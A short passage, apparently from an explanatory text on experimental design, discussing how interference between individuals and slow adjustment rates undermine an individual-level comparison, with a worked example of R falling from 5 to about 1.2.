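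The experiment compares individuals, so it doesn't work when one person's behavior affects another's, as with drivers on the same road. The operator would then have to compare whole cities. The average timescale also doesn't show how slowly some people adjust. For someone who takes 26 weeks to adjust to the longer drafts, the schedule designed for R = 5 gives an R of only about 1.2.
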